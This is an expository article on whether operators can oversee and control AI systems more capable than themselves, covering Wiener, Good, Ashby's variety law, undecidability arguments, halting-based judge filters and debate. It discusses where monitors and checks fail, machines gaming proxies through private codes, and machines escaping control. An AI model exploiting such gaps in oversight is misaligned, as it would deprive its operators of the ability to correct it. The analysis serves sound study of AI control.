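# Controlling systems more capable than their operators: the limits of oversight when an agent can magnify its own errors

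## The question and its origins

Engineering, economics and research on artificial intelligence (AI) share the problem of controlling systems more capable than their operators. An operator is the person or organisation in charge of a system and responsible for what it does. Operators normally correct a system by comparing its work with what they know to be good work. Once the system does the work better than they could, they have less to compare it with, and people disagree about how much control they keep. Mathematicians raised the problem in the 1950s, when the first machines learned to play checkers. It now arises in ordinary offices, because language models, the AI programs that write text and computer code, do work that some of their users could not do.

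Suppose a programmer looks after a company's billing software, most of which was written before he joined. A language model has rewritten the part that calculates tax in a way he could not have produced himself. The automatic tests pass, and the company wants his approval before the change goes live. He can read every line and still not know what the change will do to the rest of the software. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use AI-written code changes as an example of work that people cannot meaningfully oversee in real time. They write that tests and formal proofs can check such a change, but that even a system's active developers often do not understand what a change to its code will affect.

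The programmer faces three difficulties here, which discussions of AI often conflate. The first is whether the overseer, meaning whoever judges the work, can tell good work from bad. The second is whether the overseer can act on that judgement before the damage spreads. The third is whether uncorrected errors shrink or grow as the system becomes more capable.

Understanding a system is different from having time to supervise it. Engineers understand a car's fuel injection thoroughly, but it runs too fast for anyone to supervise by hand. The programmer, on the other hand, could spend a month on the tax code and still not understand it. How errors grow is a separate question. A more capable model presumably makes fewer mistakes, and if the remaining ones are small, a reviewer who misses half of them does little harm. But a more capable model may also do more with each mistake, and build ten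 further changes on a wrong assumption before anyone looks. In *error magnification*, a system's own later actions make an initial mistake larger. Where this effect is strong, even a reviewer who catches nearly every mistake may not catch enough.

### Oversight, control and some other terms

*Oversight* means judging what a system does or proposes, as a basis for correcting it. *Control* means the power to keep a system's effects within chosen bounds, before or while it acts. Laws and standards often use the two words loosely, so Manheim and Homewood reviewed the literature on management and AI to distinguish them. They place control before or during operation, among the technical and managerial measures that prevent failures. They place oversight mostly afterwards, or at the level of policy, where people detect failures, repair the harm and give firms a reason to avoid further failures.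 Engineers control the fuel injector by fixing its limits in advance, and nobody oversees it while it runs. When a bank discovers a fraudulent payment the next day and reverses it, its oversight has worked even though it had no control over the payment.

The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on what one counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with an inspector at the end who rejects faulty products. One can treat the inspector as overseeing the system from outside or as part of its control. The same is true of the programmer with the approval button. Either way, preventing a failure requires both recognising it in advance and having the means to stop it, so an approval step doesn't help if the person approving cannot recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood add that some firms put a human in the loop as a formality, in a system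 that was not designed to act on that person's judgement.

The *capability gap* is how much better a system is than its overseer at a particular task. This gap can close. In the late 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned checkers from experience. According to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in *God and Golem, Inc.*, the program beat Samuel rather consistently after a day or so of practice. Samuel, who was no expert, then took some instruction, practised, and began to win again.

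A *proxy* is the measurable target that a system pursues in place of what its operator wants. Wiener proposed testing machine translation by having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translate it back. If the translation is good, the result should be recognisably equivalent to the original. Independence matters because two machines trained together on this test alone could pass it perfectly using a private code that no Danish speaker could read. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on its target, and under weak pressure the two machines might never find such a code.

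*Bias* is the part of an error that recurs in the same direction, and *variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A kitchen scale that always reads 510 grams for a 500-gram bag has only bias, while one that reads 490, then 500, then 510 has only variance. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which comes to 100 for the first scale and about 67 for the second. Weighing the bag again exposes the second scale's error, and averaging the readings corrects it, but neither helps with the first. Reviewers have the same two weaknesses. Manheim and Homewood observe that people miss failures either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to find that type of failure, and that further review helps only with fallibility.

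### Wiener's four arguments

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had given its name to the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In December 1959 he lectured on the state of the field, and the lecture was published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he argued against the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so must always remain open to human correction.

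Against this, Wiener first argued that a learning machine can outrun its programmer's understanding. A simple checkers program scores each legal move by adding up weighted quantities, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops periodically to review past games and adjust the weights to suit those that ended in wins. In Wiener's example, the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. The programmer wrote the procedure for choosing the weights, but their values depend on the games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such programs played markedly better than the people who had written them. He conceded that people may in principle come to understand any machine they can make, but argued that they may do so long after the machine has finished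 its task.

The checkers program is thin evidence for so large a claim, since Samuel recovered his lead and Wiener's example had only three weights. It does show that a person can write a program without foreseeing its play. The British statistician I. J. Good gave a neater example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), reporting that some machine proofs of elementary theorems were better than the ones the programmers would have thought of. One proves that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal by noting that the triangle is congruent to BOA, the same triangle with its vertices in reverse order. Yet anyone who knows school geometry can check that proof in a minute. A machine's work may surprise its makers without being hard for them to judge, and Wiener did not distinguish between surprising work and work that is hard to judge.

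Wiener's argument about timing is stronger, and it doesn't require the machine to be intelligent. A car may hit a wall before its driver can react to what he sees, even though he has brakes. Human correction works by feedback, so it requires information about what the machine is doing now. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal from them about his position. Likewise, an operator may have an off switch but learn too late when to use it. Wiener's commercial example is a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The owner may go bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The faster the factory runs, the more unsaleable bottles it makes during each month of delay, a relation that control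 theory makes exact.

The third argument, about purpose, follows from this. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was thinking of nuclear war. Designers could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to use a war game, which has rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country. In the vocabulary above, the score is a proxy, and the machine puts it under strong optimisation pressure.

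Wiener returned to this problem in *God and Golem, Inc.*, using W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. In ordinary life people correct a badly put wish as they go along, by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected. They cannot do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal, so its designer has to foresee every step. Wiener doubted that failsafe devices could make up for this. An engineer can design a failing pump to empty itself instead of bursting because he already knows that pumps burst, but the technique is of little use against a danger that no one has recognised.

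Wiener also argued here that a partial and inadequate view of human purpose had been fairly harmless in the past only because people lacked the technical means to carry it very far. He expected the penalties for errors of foresight to increase enormously as automation came into full use. He had no measurements to support this prediction, and he left out the possibility that a more capable machine might also be better at working out what its operator meant. The omission is partly understandable, because he thought the brain's chief advantage over the computers of his day was its ability to handle vague, half-defined ideas, so he had little reason to consider a machine that could interpret a loosely worded wish.

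The last argument in the 1960 paper is about obedience. Wiener wrote that slavery is contradictory as well as cruel, because the master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of following his wishes. This is the weakest of the paper's four arguments, because the Greek had a life and interests of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener gives no reason why a machine should have any. But one can rebuild the argument without such interests, since a master who relies on advice he cannot assess will in practice follow it, whatever the adviser's motives are. Economists and AI researchers still dispute whether the weaker party can arrange to stay in charge.

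Wiener's remedy was to have a human expert work with the machine. In translation, an expert linguist would act as critic, choosing among several versions of each sentence and teaching the machine as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. In medicine, the machine would pick out elements for a diagnosis and the doctor would complete it. Wiener thought that a closed, permanent policy in a diagnostic machine would sooner or later kill patients. His remedy is sensible when the expert knows the subject better than the machine does. The programmer with the tax code does not, so for him the remedy depends on judgement he may not have.

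### Turing's switch and Good's condition

In 1951, nine years before Wiener's paper, Alan Turing considered the off switch. In a warning quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people might still keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even so, he said, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled. Wiener's ataxic patient is a fair reply to the idea of the switch, because somebody has to know which moments are strategic.

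Good, by contrast, was an enthusiast. He opened the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this he meant a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

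That proviso requires a machine that is willing to explain how to control it, and it assumes that people can tell whether the explanation is right. If they cannot, they have to rely on the machine's advice about how far to trust it. The explosion makes this problem worse, because each new design widens the capability gap between the people and the machine they would have to check. Good (1959) had touched on docility earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. That aim raises Wiener's earlier worry about putting in the right purpose.

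Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, objected in 1993 that Good had not followed his own idea to its disturbing end. In an essay that The Decoder reprinted as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that a machine of that kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This comparison has the same gap as Wiener's comparison with the Greek slave, since rabbits did not design people or choose what people would want. Good's predicted dates have been wrong (in 1962 he guessed 1978), but his condition does not depend on the date.

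### Where evidence could come from

These writers had almost nothing to observe apart from a few checkers programs and elementary proofs. Far more evidence exists now, but each kind bears on only some of the questions about judgement, timing and error growth.

Mathematical proofs apply to both timing and judgement. On timing, proofs in control theory show the limits of what any controller can do with late information. On judgement, computer scientists can prove which properties of a program no general procedure can decide, and for which problems a weak checker can verify a strong solver's answer. A proof is certain only within its assumptions, and whether the programmer's tax code meets them is a separate and usually harder question.

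Economists have long studied owners who hire managers that know the business better than they do. Their models show how a less informed party can use pay, audits and competition to get good work that it cannot judge directly. This has worked in some historical cases and failed in others, but the agents were people, with human wants and a modest advantage over their employers.

Researchers can test directly how errors grow. They can raise the optimisation pressure on a proxy, give a model longer tasks, or vary its planning horizon (how far into the future consequences affect its choices), then measure how the errors change and how much of the error is bias. They can only test existing models, so any conclusion about much stronger ones is an extrapolation.

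Other experiments test *scalable oversight*, the methods meant to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system reliably. They test judgement directly, but the experimenter has to know the right answer to score the overseer, so someone can already do what the overseer cannot. Observing people at work as they supervise machines that outperform them does not require anyone to know the answer beforehand. It also covers judgement and timing together, under real pressure and fatigue, although most of those machines are good at only one narrow task.

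## What control theory and computability theory rule out

Control theory studies mathematically how to keep a changing quantity where someone wants it, and computability theory studies what programs can work out. Writers who think nobody could control an advanced AI system have drawn on both fields. Their critics mostly accept the theorems but doubt that they apply to real machines.

### Requisite variety

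The best-known limit on controllers comes from a counting argument, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The game starts with a disturbance, which is anything outside the controller's choice that could upset the result. The controller learns what the disturbance is and picks a response, and a fixed table then gives the outcome. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities in a set its *variety*, and he asked how far a controller can reduce the variety of the outcomes.

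Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Suppose there are eight disturbances and two responses, A and B, with outcomes as follows.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome under A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome under B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

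A controller that always plays A allows all eight outcomes. If it plays A against disturbances 1 to 4 and B against 5 to 8, only a, b, c and d occur. Two responses cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four in any table that meets the condition. Each outcome appears at most once in each row, so two responses can produce the same outcome for at most two disturbances, and eight disturbances produce at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes.

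Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, the law is V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R). In bits, which are logarithms to base 2, the example has 3 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response, so at least 2 bits of outcome remain, which again means at least four outcomes.

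The law applies to information as well as action, because a controller cannot match its responses to disturbances it has no information about. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and the manoeuvres of each can have a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, far less than the enemy's ten million, so the general cannot counter every manoeuvre, however clever he is. Someone reviewing a fast machine's output may be in the same position, even if they understand every line they have time to read.

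Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about how letters can be arranged in a table, so no new device will overturn it. It therefore applies to a real case only if the table for that case meets the condition, and many do not. The programmer with the tax code can approve the change or reject it. If he approves it, different faults lead to different outcomes, but if he rejects it, the old code stays in place and every fault leads to the same outcome. An off switch works the same way. The law therefore sets no limit on an operator who is willing to stop the machine. It applies again when he wants to keep the new code and fix it, because he then needs a different correction for each fault.

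In tables between these extremes, some outcomes repeat. Ashby showed that if each outcome occurs k times under every response, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a further factor of k, so with k = 2 the example needs only two outcomes. Heylighen and Joslyn call this effect buffering. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, they warn that a popular version of the law, which requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, ignores buffering and is not true in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

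An operator also needs less variety if more than one outcome is acceptable. Ashby's thermostat, for example, only has to keep a water bath somewhere between 36 and 37 degrees. He also describes a butler who expects one of three guests and has only whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar. Of these, Mr A and Mr C drink only sherry and Mrs B drinks only gin, so two drinks are enough for the three guests. In general, the number of responses multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes must be at least the number of disturbances. With eight disturbances and one acceptable outcome, a controller needs at least eight responses, but with four acceptable outcomes it may need only two. It can need more than these minimums, depending on which outcome each response produces for each disturbance.

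Ashby thought that lowering one's standards was a somewhat trivial way to make regulation possible, but it is more useful than that for people in charge of capable machines. A company that wants tax software to give the right answers can accept any of the thousands of programs that would do so. Ashby was more interested in discovering that disturbances vary less than they seem to, which he called "the would-be regulator's only hope" when the regulator's capacity cannot be increased. If all of a model's mistakes in the tax code come from misreading one rule, a single correction fixes them, so the difficulty with such a bias is discovering it.

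### Regulation by a machine

The controller so far has done all the regulating itself. Ashby got around his own law by letting the controller choose or build something else to regulate for it. In his preface, he promised to show how hierarchies of regulators make an "amplification of regulation" possible, and the water bath example shows where the extra variety comes from.

Each minute, a draught may cool the bath, sunshine may warm it, or someone may put a cold object in it. A run of 400 such events can happen in 3^400 different ways, which is about 634 bits of variety. A person countering each event by hand would need as much variety in his responses. But each kind of event always needs the same response, so he can instead build a machine with three fixed rules, one for each kind. With three possible responses, there are 27 such machines, so choosing one takes less than 5 bits. The machine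 gets the rest of its variety from the disturbances, through its sensors. This works because the disturbances repeat, and it would fail if every event needed a different response.

A person can choose a system without understanding it. Ashby gives the example of a radio with three circuits and a switch. An owner who knows nothing about electronics can turn the switch until he gets the sound he wants, and by Ashby's definition he has then designed the radio. The person choosing doesn't have to regulate the system afterwards either. Ashby showed that if a controller sets the target and a perfect regulator counters the disturbances, the controller has complete control over the outcome, much as a passenger who cannot drive decides where a taxi goes.

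This is the most encouraging result in the book for an operator who is less capable than his machine. Stating a target takes far less variety than reaching it, so a wide capability gap does not by itself remove control. However, choosing among machines doesn't help if the person choosing cannot tell good results from bad ones. The radio's owner hears at once whether he has chosen well, but the company may not find out that its tax software is wrong until an auditor arrives. Ashby also assumed that the regulator pursues whatever target the controller sets, which counting variety cannot establish. That assumption is close to the docility that Good's whole argument depended on.

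### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Taken literally, the title implies that an overseer, such as a programmer, cannot regulate a system they do not understand.

Conant and Ashby used a version of Ashby's game with probabilities. The system is in one of several states, the regulator responds, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. They counted a regulator as best if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. To see why, suppose that a best regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state. If two of these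 responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by keeping only the one that leads to the more common outcome, so it was not a best regulator. If they lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary, so the regulator was not the simplest.

In this theorem, a *model* is only a rule that assigns a response to each state. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it follows such a rule, although nothing in it represents how the house loses heat. If one response is best in every state, the rule is to always give that response, and the model contains no information about the system. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a faulty thermostat that holds the house at 5 degrees all winter scores perfectly. The theorem is also about the best possible regulators, and most operators would settle for one that is good enough.

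The theorem requires much less of the programmer than the title suggests. His response has to depend on the state of the code in the right way, so he must be able to distinguish the states that call for different responses. A good test may or may not let him do that without understanding how the code works.

### What delay does

Ashby's controller learns of each disturbance before it has to respond, but operators often learn afterwards. Wiener had warned in general terms about corrections that come too late. If an error grows by 1% with every action a machine takes, then after n actions it is 1.01^n times its original size, or about 1.6 times after 50 actions and 145 times after 500. The 1% is illustrative and doesn't come from measurements of a real system.

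Suppose further that a reviewer checks the machine once an hour, and that a new version takes 500 actions an hour where the old one took 50. The reviewer is as skilled as before and checks as often, but the error now grows 145-fold between checks. To keep it from growing from one check to the next, he had to remove at least 39% of it each time with the old machine, and must remove at least 99.3% with the new one. A reviewer who always removes 90% would steadily reduce the old machine's error, but the new machine's error would still grow more than 14-fold every hour.

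Control theorists call a system unstable if small deviations grow when nobody intervenes, and stable if they die away. Delay in reviewing a machine's actions is dangerous mainly in unstable systems. If the machine notices and repairs its own mistakes, so that an error shrinks by 1% with each action, less than 1% of the error is left after 500 actions, and a slow reviewer does no harm. Only measurement can show whether a given AI model is stable on a given task. The operator of an unstable system can still make it pause for a check every 50 actions, though it then loses much of its speed.

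These ideas have recently returned to the discussion of AI in a less mathematical form. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than keeping a machine's effects within bounds. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and reset goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough variety to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall one.

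In this scheme, sensing fails if the indicators lag behind events, and intervention fails if it comes at the wrong time. Ashby's static game leaves out reaction time, but Chin and colleagues count a short one as part of requisite variety. They conclude that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. This follows from Ashby's law and delay alone, since even a mediocre system can send an office more changes than its staff can read. Their framework has no numbers, so it can help an operator look for the weak point in his arrangements but not work out whether he has enough variety or is fast enough.

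### The argument from the halting problem

The arguments so far concern an operator with limited responses and late information. Computability theory sets a separate limit that applies even to an overseer with unlimited time and memory. The halting problem is to determine from the text of a program and its input whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. Someone could make any proposed checker fail by writing a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts a stop and stopping if it predicts an endless run.

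*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to prove that a perfect safety checker cannot exist. Such a checker would be a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R with its input D and always returns, in finite time, a correct verdict on whether running R on D would harm people.

1. Take any program T with input I, and suppose we want to know whether T ever halts on I.
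2. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation, where T can do no harm. If that run ever finishes, HaltHarm goes on to a second step that does harm people and takes a finite time.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Without running HaltHarm, give its text to Harm, along with T and I. If Harm returns "harmful", T halts. If it returns "harmless", T never halts.
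5. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends this result from harm to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, no procedure can always decide whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs, or whether a program accepts only one password.

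"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" gets from this theorem to the claim in its title by adding assumptions about superintelligence, which is roughly what Good called an ultraintelligent machine. It assumes that the machine's program can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. Checking such a machine would then involve checking arbitrary programs, which the theorem rules out.

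The paper defines containing a machine as stopping it when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. The proof depends on the second condition, because a guard that blocked every program would prevent all harm. A more useful guard might allow only programs it can prove harmless. If harm were precisely defined, this guard would never let a harmful program through, though it would sometimes block a harmless one. Compilers for some programming languages already do this for certain memory errors, and reject some programs that would have run safely. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that a checker's error rate can at best be very small but never zero, although all of the errors could be false alarms.

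The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge raised a different objection soon after the paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) pointed out that the theorem covers all programs, simple ones as well as clever ones. Anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, though the same reasoning would make all software unpredictable. Likewise, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no general procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Safety engineers work on one program at a time and can write it so that it is easy to check. CSER also rejected the added assumption, because a designer can build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and the system can solve the problems people care about without doing so.

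Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling, but thought such restrictions useless for a machine that has to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a guess about engineering that the theorem does not support. CSER granted that a complex program can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and considered this a great potential source of risk.

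The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, gives some idea of what lies between the two positions. A busy beaver is a tiny abstract computer that, for a fixed number of internal states, writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had settled the question only for machines with fewer than five states. The five-state record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and some forty other machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. So people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but the work may grow steeply with size, and a modern AI system is much larger than a five-state machine.

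*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But unpredictability is compatible with control. The thermostat in Ashby's water bath keeps the water at 36 degrees, even though nobody can predict when a draught or a cold flask will cool it.

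### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the most sweeping claim of this kind, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He draws on evidence from computability and many other fields. He begins with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally make sure a problem is solvable before they put effort into it, he writes, but nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that highly capable machines can be controlled.

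He then takes up the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that whoever solved that version could handle the easier ones, and that advancing technology will eventually force people to face it, perhaps with only one attempt. He expects confinement, off switches and tripwires to work only for a time. Strict obedience would not be enough either, because orders conflict, human language is ambiguous, and a machine can carry out an order literally in a way nobody wanted. He thinks safety cannot be partial when humanity's survival is at stake, and he concludes that the problem has no solution because the best anyone can hope for is "safer" AI.

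Much of Yampolskiy's argument depends on how strict a standard of control he sets. A solution to the hardest case would also cover the easier ones, but failing to solve it would not show that the easier ones are unsolvable. He says that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and he leaves intermediate cases, which include every AI system now in use, for later work. His claim about partial safety is also hard to accept, because nobody would be indifferent between a design with a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and one with a one in a million chance.

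The lack of a proof that control is possible is weaker than a proof that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on two uses of the word "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is after the first, but his argument from the burden of proof supports only the second. It is still a reasonable warning to anyone who assumes that a solution exists.

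### Machines that always halt

If no checker works for every program, designers can restrict themselves to programs they can check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept the undecidability result and restate its proof, but observe that a designer can start from a few components that provably have some desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

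They also propose to use only systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications, and then delivers its output. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is hardly practical, because even for inputs of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, the number of possible inputs has 241 digits.

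Physical computers have finite memories, so they cannot keep entering new states forever, and in theory one can decide anything about them by exhaustive search. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer this way takes a far larger computer, and checking that one takes a still larger one. A memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and they suggest that a number like 2^80 might be manageable.

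As a practical measure, Melo and colleagues propose a filter in which a second program, the judge, examines each output together with the input that produced it. If the judge accepts the output, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system releases a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. Provided that the model and the judge both halt, the system never releases an output the judge rejects, however capable or badly designed the model is. A weak operator can therefore have this guarantee over a strong machine. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge. The company's automatic tests are a judge of this kind, and the programmer still did not know whether to approve the model's new tax code after it passed them.

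The guarantee is also easy to lose. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly, letting it use tools and feeding back the results. Each call may halt while the agent runs forever, so a judge that examines only single outputs has not checked whether the agent as a whole halts. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest subtracting from the system's reward a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing, but this ensures a stop only if the system really does maximise that reward.

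A system that halts is not necessarily safe. Melo and colleagues state that their halting constraint makes alignment (a system's doing what its designers intend) decidable in principle but does not ensure it. For example, a limit of 500 actions would guarantee that an agent stops, but if its error grew by 1% with each action, the error would be 145 times its original size by then.

### Machines that change themselves

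Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers this proposal in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that one fixed system that is finite and always halts can be checked in principle, though in the worst case the check would take impossibly long. But he objects that a machine that rewrites itself may become any of an unlimited number of finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list exactly those logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues from this theorem that a check which works for each finite machine individually does not give a general certificate for all of them.

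He then represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its successor, and asks whether a property such as safety will survive the next change. Rice's theorem applies again, because whether a program's successor is safe depends on what the program computes, and some programs have safe successors while others do not. No general procedure can therefore tell whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe in its next version. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he calls narrow. He argues that a second AI system supervising the first would not help, because it would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. It is doubtful that the supervisor must be as general, since checking an argument can take much less ability than producing it.

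CSER's reply to the earlier paper works here too, because the proof covers every way a machine might change itself, and a designer need not permit them all. The designer could require each new version to come with a proof that it still follows a stated rule, and have a simple program check the proof before the change takes effect. Software engineers call this proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita discusses it along with confinement and planning over a limited horizon, and argues that all such methods sacrifice some of the machine's generality, the speed of checking, or the exactness of the guarantee. This is fair, and it makes his disagreement with Melo and colleagues smaller than their titles suggest. Both accept that a designer can have guarantees by restricting what the machine may become. They disagree about whether the restricted machine would still be the general intelligence that people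 want to build, and neither Rice's theorem nor Trakhtenbrot's has any bearing on how much useful ability it would lose.

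## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Proof-carrying code is useful because checking a proof can take far less ability than finding one. Factoring is a simpler example. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 with pencil and paper may spend a quarter of an hour on trial divisions, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can confirm it by multiplying. With numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply at once, while no known method would find the factors in a lifetime on an ordinary machine. A reader can check a fully written-out proof in much the same way, even if its author is dishonest or cleverer than he is, because each line must follow from earlier ones by a rule he knows.

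P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, such as a pair of factors, that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. Many questions seem to have no short certificate. To show that a chess position is lost for Black, one has to give a reply to every move Black could make, then to every move Black could make after that, and the full list would be too long to read.

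### Questioning a stronger prover

An overseer who can ask questions can check more than one who only reads. Suppose a friend says she can tell two brands of cola apart, but you can't taste any difference. You repeatedly toss a coin to choose a brand, pour it out of her sight and ask her which it is. Someone guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so after 20 correct answers you can believe her, even though you still can't taste the difference.

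In an *interactive proof*, a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can make random choices questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, but must fail with high probability if the statement is false, whatever strategy it uses. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that the questions a verifier can settle this way, a class called IP, are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One such question is which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

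The proof of IP = PSPACE turns the question into a claim about polynomials, using arithmetic with remainders. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at 10 points at most. If the prover gives a false polynomial of that degree and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the chance that it matches the true one there is at most 1 in 100,000. If it doesn't match, the prover has to support it with another false claim about something slightly simpler, and so on, until the claim is simple enough for the verifier to calculate himself.

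This would suit a weak overseer well if all his questions were mathematical. But the method requires him to evaluate the claim at values such as 17, when the original question allowed only yes or no. A lawyer can judge a contract in which a clause applies, or one in which it doesn't, but not one in which it applies to degree 17. Computer scientists model human judgement as a *black box*, which answers questions without revealing how it works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation may consult a black box.

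### Debate

A second prover who competes with the first restores the result. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems with the following game.

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
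5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Once training is over, the operator can use the answers without holding the debates.

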